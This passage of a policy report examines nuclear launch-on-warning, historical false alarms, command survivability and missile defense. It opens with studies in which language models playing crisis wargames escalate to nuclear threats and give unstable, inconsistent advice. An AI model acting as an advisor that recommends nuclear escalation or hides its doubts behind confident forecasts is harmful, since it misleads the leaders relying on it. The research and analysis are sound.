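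The deadlines also made the models' forecasts worse, which matters if a leader uses an AI advisor to predict an adversary. In open-ended games the forecasts were often good, and Claude's missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 points on the escalation ladder. But in a standoff with a 12-turn limit, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini made similar mistakes twice. In one case it noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop at a threat. A leader who saw only that forecast, and not Gemini's doubt, would have had no reason to question it.

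### Newer models and other tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since Payne's tournament, so his scores for the three models he tested may not hold for their successors. Payne thinks that GPT-5.2's usual restraint came from training on human ratings, which reward a model for avoiding harmful answers, and that a deadline could override that restraint. He acknowledges that this is a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI can see the details of the training.

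In a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. In the half of the scenarios that were about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

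The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though only 1.9% of the time, and it also recommended no escalation more often than the others.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but the two studies measured different things. Jensen and colleagues counted answers to single questions, while Payne counted whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a game that could last 40 turns, against an opponent that was also escalating. A model that seldom recommends a nuclear threat when asked once could still make one in most long games.

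Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. This makes the problem with Payne's design more concrete, since a story about survival can make some models more likely to choose nuclear weapons even without a deadline. The added sentences did not mention time, so the benchmark cannot show what a deadline would have done.

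For a leader short of time, the study's most useful result may be how often the models' answers to the same question varied. All five answers matched in only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for some of the variation, but advice on whether to threaten nuclear war should not depend on the order of the options. A staff with a day to spare could check for this by asking an AI advisor the same question twenty times, while a president with three minutes would probably ask once and assume the model would give the same answer again.

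Earlier studies found similar instability. Jensen and colleagues cite 2024 wargames by Rivera and colleagues in which most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. At least one study, a 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues about a conflict between the United States and China, compared models with human experts. The models' responses could be more aggressive, although the game had no nuclear options.

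### People advised by AI

The people in Weiner and Kütt's The Nuclear Biscuit got their advice from simulated humans, and Payne's AI models did not advise anyone, so neither study randomly varied how much time a person advised by AI had to decide.

The European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank, came closer to the situation a future leader might face by holding a workshop with a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis. Participants, including military advisers, worked with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The organizers wanted to see how human and machine biases interact, which is a different question from how much time people need to notice those biases.

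An experiment on decision time would give everyone the same warning and the same AI advisor, which would sometimes be wrong. Researchers would randomly assign some people ten minutes and others several hours, then count how often each group caught the advisor's mistakes. They would also need groups working without AI to tell whether people who missed a mistake had trusted the machine too much or had stuck to their first opinion, as the Joint Chiefs still did after most of a week in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

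## Launching on warning of attack, and proposals to give it up

A president who had given up launching on warning could let the countdown in Weiner and Kütt's simulation run out. US officials were raising doubts about launch on warning almost two decades before it entered the war plan.

### How the United States acquired the option

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower on science, told him that sensors able to spot Soviet missiles at takeoff would give the United States time to fire its own before the enemy could destroy them. Planners at the National Security Council objected in 1960, according to documents in the National Security Archive's collection. They pointed out that the early-warning radars then under construction would give only fifteen minutes' notice, and that a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be called back. They wanted a system that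 reported actual nuclear explosions.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961, took both sides on launch on warning. He assured a senator that fifteen minutes was enough to check a warning, meet with the president and launch. But according to a witness, he also told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles.

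New equipment made launching on warning practical. According to Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001), early liquid-fueled missiles could take fifteen minutes to launch, while the solid-fueled Minuteman, which arrived in 1962, took seconds. In the early 1970s, infrared satellites increased warning time to between 25 and 30 minutes. They also seemed more reliable than the older sensors. A White House analyst reported in 1969 that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false, whereas the new satellites might produce one false alarm a year.

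American missile crews practiced launching on warning before it was official policy. In May 1970 American arms negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the defense secretary hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. Blair, a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practicing it a hundred times. Planners added a launch-under-attack option, using only the silo missiles, to the war plan on October 1, 1979.

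By then many officials thought the silos were becoming vulnerable, because the Soviet Union could put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, had argued since 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos unattractive. RAND analysts agreed in 1975 that the United States should develop the ability, but advised against announcing it as policy. They also thought the silo missiles were not important enough to justify depending on launch on warning.

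### Objections from the White House staff

In a memo in the fall of 1979, William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, called the new option "unwise." He thought the warning system was not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He also objected to the targets, mainly Soviet silos that would already be empty. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the American warheads in the second. Odom wanted his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to ask Brown to withdraw the option, but the memo probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk.

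Odom's point about empty silos still matters because defenders of launch on warning often count the missiles it would save without considering what those missiles would hit.

A 1981 Pentagon study described the chance of reliably carrying out a launch under attack as "extremely low". In one scenario, commanders had three and a half minutes from when the first Soviet missile broke the surface of the sea until their communications were destroyed. The Reagan administration spent heavily on command systems partly to fix this problem.

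Reagan's instructions in National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13) were deliberately ambiguous. The United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. Bombers were simpler because they could take off on warning and turn back. Despite the policy of not relying on it, planners expanded the launch-under-attack option during the same decade to include bombers and submarine missiles as well as silo missiles.

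### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, less than six weeks after the option entered the war plan, a test scenario showing a massive Soviet attack somehow reached the live displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs missile warning. The same false data appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles.

In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown told Carter that officers noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers ruled out an attack in under six minutes; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president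 was not aboard. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

The next major alarm took longer to resolve. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, a duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down,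 but then the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Several minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders and is one step below the conference that includes the president. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first reading, by which time a real missile from the Soviet Union would have landed.

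The cause was a failing computer chip worth less than fifty cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so they could not see the error.

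Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they reported that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people had caught the machine error.

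Podvig is less impressed, and asks why the duty officer called a more serious conference instead of ending the alert if everyone knew the data were false. He thinks the officers were following checklists that had no entry for what to do when they did not trust the machine. On June 6 the chip failed again while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. SAC sent the crews back to their bombers and kept the alert going for thirteen minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

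During one of these alarms, Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 missiles were on the way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979. Podvig dates them to June 3, 1980, which better fits the hour and the 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen.

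NORAD afterward changed the format of its line-check message and added a display of its outgoing data. It also built a separate site for testing software, according to the GAO audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. These were sensible repairs, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false reports had not stopped.

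### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking satellite warnings, had to judge whether these warnings were real. Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think the satellite had detected sunlight. The sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up almost exactly, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into sensors meant to detect rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union had put the satellite system into service only that year.

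Petrov had learned that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, according to the Sun Journal, and he waited about fifteen minutes to find out whether he was right.

His report may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. Several levels of command above him would still have had to assess the warning, and Soviet plans of the time probably called for waiting until warheads exploded on Soviet soil. Blair thought launching on warning became central to Soviet plans as warning systems improved.

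The American officers caught their errors because they could compare one display with separate data from satellites and radars. Petrov had only the satellites, so he relied on an assumption about how the enemy would behave. The assumption was right that night, but it could have misled him in a deliberately small attack. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the American alarms, argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if relations with Moscow had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. Such a coincidence was plausible. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that Soviet submarines fired four missiles during a training exercise in March 1980, and that one briefly seemed to threaten an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A Norwegian research rocket caused a similar scare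 in Russia in 1995.

Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a number. The officers at SAC could phone NORAD to check a number, but a call might not have settled anything if nobody at NORAD knew how the AI had reached its assessment.

### What a government would have to change

David Wright, a physicist who worked on nuclear policy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted President Obama to take silo-based missiles off high alert and eliminate the options for launching on warning. Wright notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the "Re-Alerting Race"* (2016) that no US doctrine requires a launch on warning. The United States keeps it as an option, so a president who only promised not to depend on it would be repeating roughly what Reagan wrote in NSDD-13.

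A declared policy could go further and rule out launch on warning. The president could announce this in a speech, and a successor could reverse it just as easily. But unless the war plans also changed, the launch-under-attack options would still be in the nuclear football, and the head of Strategic Command would still brief the president on them while the incoming missiles were in the air.

Changing the plans would mean removing the options for launching on warning and preparing others for use after an attack, with targets chosen on the assumption that the silos had been destroyed. Training would have to change too. Blair practiced launching on warning a hundred times while officials were disowning the strategy, which suggests that crews and commanders do what they have rehearsed. Exercises would have to include a president who says "wait" and officers who treat that as a normal order.

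Even without launch-on-warning options, a president with sole authority could order one of the other prepared strikes within minutes as long as the missiles remained ready to fire. Only physical changes to the missiles would prevent that, which is why Wright combines the two measures. But removing the options alone would not create a re-alerting race, because no one would have to put the missiles back on alert in a crisis.

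If the whole system actually adopted the policy, a president facing an apparent missile attack would no longer have to decide within ten minutes. The uncertainty would last until the warheads were due to land, at most about half an hour after launch. The president could then take hours or days to choose a response, provided that someone with authority survived and could still communicate with the submarines. Giving up launch on warning would add no time in a regional war in which nuclear weapons had already exploded, because the threat to missile silos does not set the deadline there.

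### What would be left without the silos

The United States has about 1,770 deployed nuclear warheads, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). About 400 are on silo missiles, 970 on submarine missiles, 300 at bomber bases in the United States and 100 at air bases in Europe. A president who rides out an attack before responding could, at worst, lose every silo missile and whatever else the enemy can hit.

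| What the attack destroys | Warheads left | Share of the 1,770 |
|---|---|---|
| Every silo missile | 1,370 | 77% |
| Silo missiles and all weapons at air bases | 970 | 55% |
| The same, plus half of the submarine warheads | 485 | 27% |
| The same, plus three-quarters of the submarine warheads | About 240 | 14% |

The last two rows are assumptions. Some submarines are always in port, where an enemy could destroy them, and the number at sea varies. The table leaves out bombers that took off in time and about 1,930 warheads in storage, many of which an attacker would probably try to destroy.

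Whether 485 or 240 warheads are enough depends on their purpose. Either number could destroy the largest cities of any country, so an attacker who cares about its cities would have little to gain. Neither would be enough to destroy most of Russia's remaining nuclear forces and military bases. People who think deterrence requires that ability consider the loss of the silo missiles serious, while people who think the threat to cities and industry is enough do not.

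### How likely is it that a warning is real? An illustration

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a leader should believe a warning. It gives the chance of an attack, A, once a warning, W, has arrived:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

If the sensors always detect a real attack, and both attacks and false alarms are rare, this is close to a simple fraction: the rate of attacks divided by the rate of attacks plus the rate of false alarms. **The attack rates below are invented to show how the rule works. They are not estimates.**

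One of the false-alarm rates is based on counts. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections of possible threats to North America from January 1979 through June 1980. Four alarms in that period, about 2.7 a year, led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the stage that includes the president. The other rows use an assumed rate of one false alarm convincing enough to reach the president every fifty years.

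| Situation | Assumed chance of an attack | Assumed rate of false alarms | Chance that the warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conference, calm year | 1 in 1,000 that year | 2.7 a year | 0.04% |
| Warning that reaches the president, calm year | 1 in 1,000 that year | 1 in 50 years | 5% |
| Warning that reaches the president, tense year | 1 in 100 that year | 1 in 50 years | 33% |
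| Warning that reaches the president, crisis week | 1 in 1,000 that week | 1 in 50 years | 72% |
| Same crisis week, with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 that week | 1 in 5 years | 21% |

The same warning has a 5% chance of being real in a calm year and a 72% chance in a crisis. A president would be right to take it more seriously in a crisis, but the difference comes entirely from a guess about how likely the enemy was to attack. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, as armies move missiles and nervous officers become slower to dismiss a strange signal. The last row shows how much an increase in false alarms matters.

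The content of a warning also helps in judging whether it is real. Petrov reasoned, in an informally Bayesian way, that a fault could easily produce a warning of five missiles, but an American first strike would almost certainly involve more.

How sure a president should be before launching depends on how much worse it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake than to lose the silo missiles in a real attack. If it would be 100 times as bad, launching would make sense only if the chance that the warning was real exceeded 100/101, or about 99%. If it would be ten times as bad, the threshold would be about 91%. None of the warnings in the table reaches either threshold. Waiting for the warheads to land would give enough certainty, because false reports of hundreds of nuclear explosions are far less likely than false reports of missiles.

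This calculation leaves out the possibility that launch on warning deters an attack, which supporters see as its main benefit. Giving up the option would be a bad trade if it raised the chance of a deliberate attack by more than it lowered the chance of a mistaken launch.

### The case for keeping the option

Supporters of launch on warning argue that it deters attack because the attacker cannot be sure the silos will still be full. State Department intelligence officials made this argument in the early 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts still make a version of it, saying that a president who can respond either promptly or later has more flexibility, which strengthens deterrence.

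If the United States renounced launch on warning, an attacker would still face much of the uncertainty about whether American missiles would launch before they were hit. The attacker could not verify a promise to wait, and as long as the missiles could still fire quickly, it would have to plan for a president breaking that promise under attack. It would also still have to target the silos, which would take about 800 warheads at two per silo. But rivals who doubt the promise would not be much reassured by it either, so the main benefit would be in how American officials behave during an alarm.

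Supporters also worry that a president who could not launch vulnerable silo missiles after a warning might be tempted to launch them before one. At a White House meeting in 1971, officials asked how leaders would react in a crisis if they thought a large part of their force was vulnerable. Wright answers that the submarines provide the deterrent, so the president has no need to save the silo missiles. K. Wayne Smith, a Nixon aide, thought that launch on warning would itself encourage one side or the other to act too soon in a crisis.

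The hardest objection to answer is that the submarine force may become less dependable. Almost every argument for riding out an attack assumes that an enemy cannot find the submarines. But they stay in service for decades, and better sensors or faster analysis of ocean data could make them easier to find. A flaw in a missile or warhead design could also disable much of the submarine force at once. The 400 silo warheads would then make up a much larger share of the remaining arsenal.

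This is a good reason to keep more than one kind of nuclear weapon, but a weaker reason to launch on warning today. An enemy would have to find and destroy nearly all the submarines at sea at about the same time, and the United States would probably see signs of that ability before it was complete. It could then restore the option to launch on warning, provided it had not dismantled the missiles.

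Some supporters also think critics exaggerate the danger. They argue that presidents can always choose to wait, and that nobody today would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. That is probably true when tensions are low, but most players in Weiner and Kütt's simulated crisis launched.

On balance, the evidence favors giving up launch on warning while the submarines remain hard to find. Without that option, the United States would lose a minority of its warheads in an attack, many of which would otherwise land on empty silos if Odom's criticism of the 1979 plan still applies. The main uncertainty is how rivals would react, since no country with silos full of ready missiles and a working warning system has given up the option.

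### US and Russian policy after New START

The United States still has the option of launching on warning of an attack. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of a warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", and Obama told officials to reduce the role of launch under attack in planning, but neither removed the option. As of February 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues, it was unclear whether the second Trump administration would carry out a review of nuclear policy.

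Russia's position is harder to establish because less of the record is public. The National Security Archive considers Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strong evidence that Russia plans to strike back on warning. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The doctrine permits a launch before the warheads land but does not require one. China has been moving toward a similar option.

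New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It limited how many weapons each side could deploy, not how quickly it could fire them, so its expiry did not by itself change either country's launch policy. But it could make launch on warning more tempting, because each side can now add several hundred stored warheads to its missiles. More Russian warheads would make it easier to attack American silos, and putting several warheads on each American silo missile, as a congressional commission recommended in 2023, would make each silo a more valuable target.

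The two countries have also lost the information they got through New START, which could help officers judge a strange signal. Under the treaty, they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. They expect the Minuteman to stay in its silos until at least 2050, because its replacement is running at least four years late.

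## Command systems that survive an attack, so that the decision can wait

Giving up launch on warning helps only if someone with authority can still reach the submarines after the warheads land. Bruce Blair argued for decades that neither superpower could count on this during the Cold War. Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, reports that Blair wrote a highly classified analysis for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on nuclear command systems, which are the sensors, communications, people and procedures that leaders use to receive warning and to order or withhold a launch.

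### Why the command system matters more than the silos

Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, but their crews need an order and the codes that unlock the weapons. According to *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018), one of about eight high-level command centers sends both together. In what strategists call decapitation, an enemy could destroy those centers, or kill the president and the legal successors, and leave hundreds of working missiles with nobody able to fire them.

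An attack on the command system would take far fewer warheads than an attack on hundreds of silos. *MAD Fiction* (Blair 2014) describes declassified studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Missiles from submarines off the coast could have arrived in six minutes, possibly before anyone had told the president. Ford cites Blair's estimate that in the early 1970s commanders could have controlled at most half of the American weapons that survived an attack.

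A president who feared decapitation therefore had a strong reason to order a launch before the warheads landed, even if the submarines were safe.

Governments also dealt with this problem in other ways, none of them reassuring. Every Cold War president except Kennedy explicitly gave senior commanders authority to launch if the president was dead or unreachable, and Kennedy left his predecessor's instructions in place. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand, a system that would launch missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications from the Kremlin and the General Staff had failed. The Program on Science and Global Security (2023) points out that this was less of a hair trigger than launching on warning, because it required real explosions. Blair thought planners on both sides came to prefer striking first, while their leaders and communications were still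 intact.

Some analysts think Blair exaggerated. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) considers Ashton Carter's assessment the most credible of the mid-1980s. Carter, later the defense secretary, found that the command system would assure massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike, though the retaliation might have been less coherent and effective than planned. Both views could be right, since disorganized retaliation could devastate a country without destroying a long list of particular targets. Blair believed that those lists helped push the United States toward launching early.

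Blair and his coauthors wanted officers to spend the first minutes after a warning getting the president to safety, before asking for any decision. A president has only about ten minutes to get clear of the White House and can't easily join a secure conference while boarding a helicopter, so time spent on the decision would leave less time to escape.

### An order that the president can cancel

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, has proposed a way to wait that does not depend on the command system surviving. After watching many exercises, he concluded that a president would probably be unsure whether a warning was real, and might see no choice except launching at once or doing nothing. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls his third option "decide under attack". It would work like this:

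1. Sensors report an attack, and officers brief the president as they would now.
2. The president chooses a response but orders it to begin a few hours later. It would use submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off right away, and any silo missiles that survived.
3. Commanders send the order while their communications still work.
4. If no warheads land, the president cancels the order before the response begins.
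5. If warheads do land, a president who is alive and in contact with the forces can still change the order. Otherwise the crews carry it out.

The submarines have to survive a real attack, but the command system does not, because the crews already have their orders. It has to work only after a false alarm, when no attack has damaged it.

| Situation | Launch at once | Wait without giving an order | Give a delayed order |
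|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | Nuclear war by mistake | Close call | President cancels |
| Real attack, president still in contact | Retaliation that nobody can change | President decides later | President confirms, changes or cancels |
| Real attack, president dead or cut off | Retaliation | Depends on a successor and working communications | Crews carry out the order |
| False warning, then contact fails for some other reason | Nuclear war by mistake | Close call | Nuclear war by mistake |

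Winnefeld considers the last row the only risk, and an extremely remote one, but there is at least one more. Suppose a Russian crew fired a single missile at Washington by accident or without permission, and it killed the president. The attack would be real, so a few hours later American crews would carry out whatever the president had ordered in the first minutes of alarm, even if Russian leaders were trying to explain what had happened. A successor could stop the crews only by taking charge and reaching all of them in time.

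Cancelling an order may also be difficult. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) examines what happens when a president who fears losing contact authorizes further strikes in advance. Crews that have received unlock codes can use them until someone physically delivers new ones. Delivery often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which may need days or weeks to return to port. The article is not about Winnefeld's plan, but a delayed order would create much the same situation. After a false alarm, crews across the force would still hold valid codes, and a submarine that missed the cancellation might fire on schedule.

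Any delayed launch order needs a rule for what crews do if they hear nothing more. If they launch, a broken radio could start a war, but if they hold their fire, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the president. Winnefeld would have them launch. He distinguishes his plan from the Soviet Dead Hand because the president, not a machine, makes the decision, but he could usefully borrow the Dead Hand's requirement for evidence of nuclear explosions. The crews would then need a way to learn of the explosions, so retaliation would again depend partly on communications.

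The plan adds a few hours to find out whether an attack is real, which is plenty because real missiles would have landed long before then. The delay would also expose a false alarm from an AI advisor, without anyone having to work out how the system had gone wrong. But the president would still have only the same few minutes to choose a response, and if the president died, that hurried choice would stand. Like giving up launch on warning, the plan would add no time in a regional war.

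Winnefeld's proposal would cost little to carry out and would weaken deterrence only slightly, because it keeps the option of launching immediately. Keeping that option also means the proposal would not protect a president whose advisers were pressing for an immediate launch.

### Making it possible to ride out an attack

Ford would also leave the missiles on alert. He wants to remove the reasons for firing them early, mainly by strengthening the command system so that a president could wait out an attack and still direct the response.

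During the Cold War, the United States tried to build command systems that could survive an attack, but it repeatedly struggled because the Soviet Union could add warheads more cheaply than the United States could protect communications. One project, Sanguine, would have buried transmitters in concrete capsules so that commanders could reach submerged submarines during a nuclear war. The government canceled it as Soviet missiles came to carry more warheads. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, admitted in 1983 that earlier planning had been "blind to command and control" issues. Blair thought the repairs that followed never made riding out an attack a credible option.

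In 2010 Ford argued that smaller arsenals had made the task more realistic. American war plans had reportedly listed about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 but 2,500 ten years later, and New START was about to limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. This part of his case is weaker now that the treaty has expired.

Blair and colleagues list some newer threats that have little to do with the number of warheads: anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks on warning data, and quiet Russian submarines that could fire cruise missiles at Washington from nearby waters. A president might get almost no warning of such a missile. More bunkers near the capital would not help much, but it would help to have successors and command posts elsewhere, with working links to American submarines.

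If the command system survived an attack, the president could take hours or days to respond. Better sensors would add far less time. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection of a large missile attack would gain only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They recommend making command more survivable, though they also want to keep the option of a prompt launch. Better command would also help in a regional war. Chambers and colleagues warn that the present system is designed for a massive missile attack, whereas a long war could involve months of cyberattacks and strikes on satellites before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

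### Would a president trust it?

Riding out an attack without giving any order takes more trust than giving a delayed order. A president who gives a delayed order has to believe that communications work now, while one who waits has to believe that they will still work after the attack and that a successor could take over if necessary.

The head of Strategic Command told the Senate in 2019 that the system was "ready, reliable, and effective". According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, his command tries to measure this by calculating the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. The calculation uses tests that run from sending the message to releasing the weapon. These tests are better evidence than an official's assurance, but none can include a real nuclear attack on the system.

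Officers could also undermine the option to wait without meaning to. Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, recalled that official policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". His predecessors had built procedures that pushed the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the new equipment in the current overhaul, which may include machine learning, may not be enough while launch under attack remains an option at the emergency conference. A president is more likely to wait if officers can say which command posts and submarines they expect to keep in contact with.

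### Missile defense as a source of time

Ford's other remedy is missile defense. A leader who could shoot down a few missiles would have less reason to answer a small attack, or a false report of one, before any missiles landed. He cites the Norwegian research rocket that led President Boris Yeltsin to open his nuclear briefcase in 1995. But the example also weakens Ford's argument, because by his own account Russia had already had defensive missiles for decades.

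A defense has to be very good before a leader can rely on it. Suppose, for illustration, that it stops each warhead with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all n warheads is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% for one warhead, 59% for five and 35% for ten. A president told that ten warheads were coming would know that at least one would probably get through.

In 2018, Blair and colleagues considered American missile defenses marginally effective against North Korea and effectively useless against a massive Russian or Chinese attack. Missile defense therefore adds time mainly in small attacks, when a president already has little reason to hurry because most of the silos are safe. The main exception is a small attack on the leadership, where stopping one missile aimed at Washington could keep the president alive and allow more time to decide.

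Critics object that rivals will respond to missile defenses by building more missiles. A country that expects to have only a few dozen warheads left after an American first strike has to worry that even a mediocre shield could stop many of them. It can build more or plan to fire earlier. Blair and colleagues think that Russia and China overrate American defenses, and that this makes them more inclined to launch a large first strike if deterrence seems to be failing. Ford concedes that the first country to build a comprehensive shield might be tempted to attack a less protected rival.

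The current American program is much more ambitious than the limited defense Ford discussed. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, with some interceptors in space. That May he put the cost of the project, now called Golden Dome, at $175 billion and promised to have it working before his term ends in January 2029. Russia and China called the plan destabilizing in a joint statement the same month.

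Rivals' response to missile defense could make Ford's first remedy harder to achieve. When Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered torpedo and a maneuvering glide weapon in 2018, he described them as answers to American missile defense. Blair and colleagues list the same kinds of weapons among the threats to the American command system. If missile defense led rivals to build more of them, a president could have less time to decide.

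### The overhaul of the American system

The United States last comprehensively updated its nuclear command system in the 1980s, according to *NC3* (Hersman, Brewer and Claeys 2020). One layer of the system handles daily operations and crises, and a second, smaller layer is supposed to keep the president connected to the defense secretary and senior commanders during a nuclear attack. Responsibility was scattered across the Pentagon for decades, which left some parts of the system incompatible with others. In 2018 the Pentagon put Strategic Command in charge, and a new center to direct the work began operating in April 2019.

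The overhaul will take many more years, so a president facing a warning of attack in 2026 would still depend partly on the old system. In April 2024 the Air Force awarded a $13 billion contract to replace its aging airborne command posts, with work scheduled to run until 2036. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that modernizing command, communications and early warning would cost more than $70 billion over ten years.

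That projection is less than half of Trump's figure for Golden Dome, although the two cover different periods. Investing in command systems is a better way than Golden Dome to give a president more time, because they would help after a large attack as well as a small one and give rivals less reason to build more missiles. Blair and colleagues would pay for them by eliminating the silo missiles and most of the planned bombers.

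### How a rival might read it

A command system that can survive an attack and direct a careful response can also direct a long nuclear war. Ford acknowledges that real survivability "necessarily entails" some ability to fight one. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders had reason to suspect that the American command system was meant for this, because Weinberger's Defense Department openly wanted to carry out controlled nuclear counterattacks over a long period and hold weapons in reserve for coercion.

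The same equipment can support the opposite reading. Moscow built deep bunkers and a national network of buried antennas, and Ford takes its underground shelters for leaders as a sign that it wanted to be able to ride out an attack. The choice of targets matters more than the bunkers. Blair and colleagues propose that the United States stop targeting rivals' nuclear forces and instead threaten industry and government facilities, which it would not have to destroy quickly. A rival can't inspect the target list, but it could see the United States dismantling its silo missiles.

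The United States could also misread an attack on its own command system. Hersman and her coauthors report that nearly all parts of that system serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack a warning satellite to protect its own troops from American missile defenses. Washington could mistake this for the start of a decapitation attempt, which would give the president a reason to hurry even though no one had launched a nuclear missile.

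## Taking missiles off alert

A stronger command system gives a president less reason to fire quickly, but de-alerting makes a quick launch impossible because crews would need hours, days or longer to get the missiles ready. The United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of warheads off alert in the autumn of 1991. Both kept other missiles ready to fire within minutes, and analysts still disagree about whether de-alerting those would be safe.

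### The 1991 stand-down

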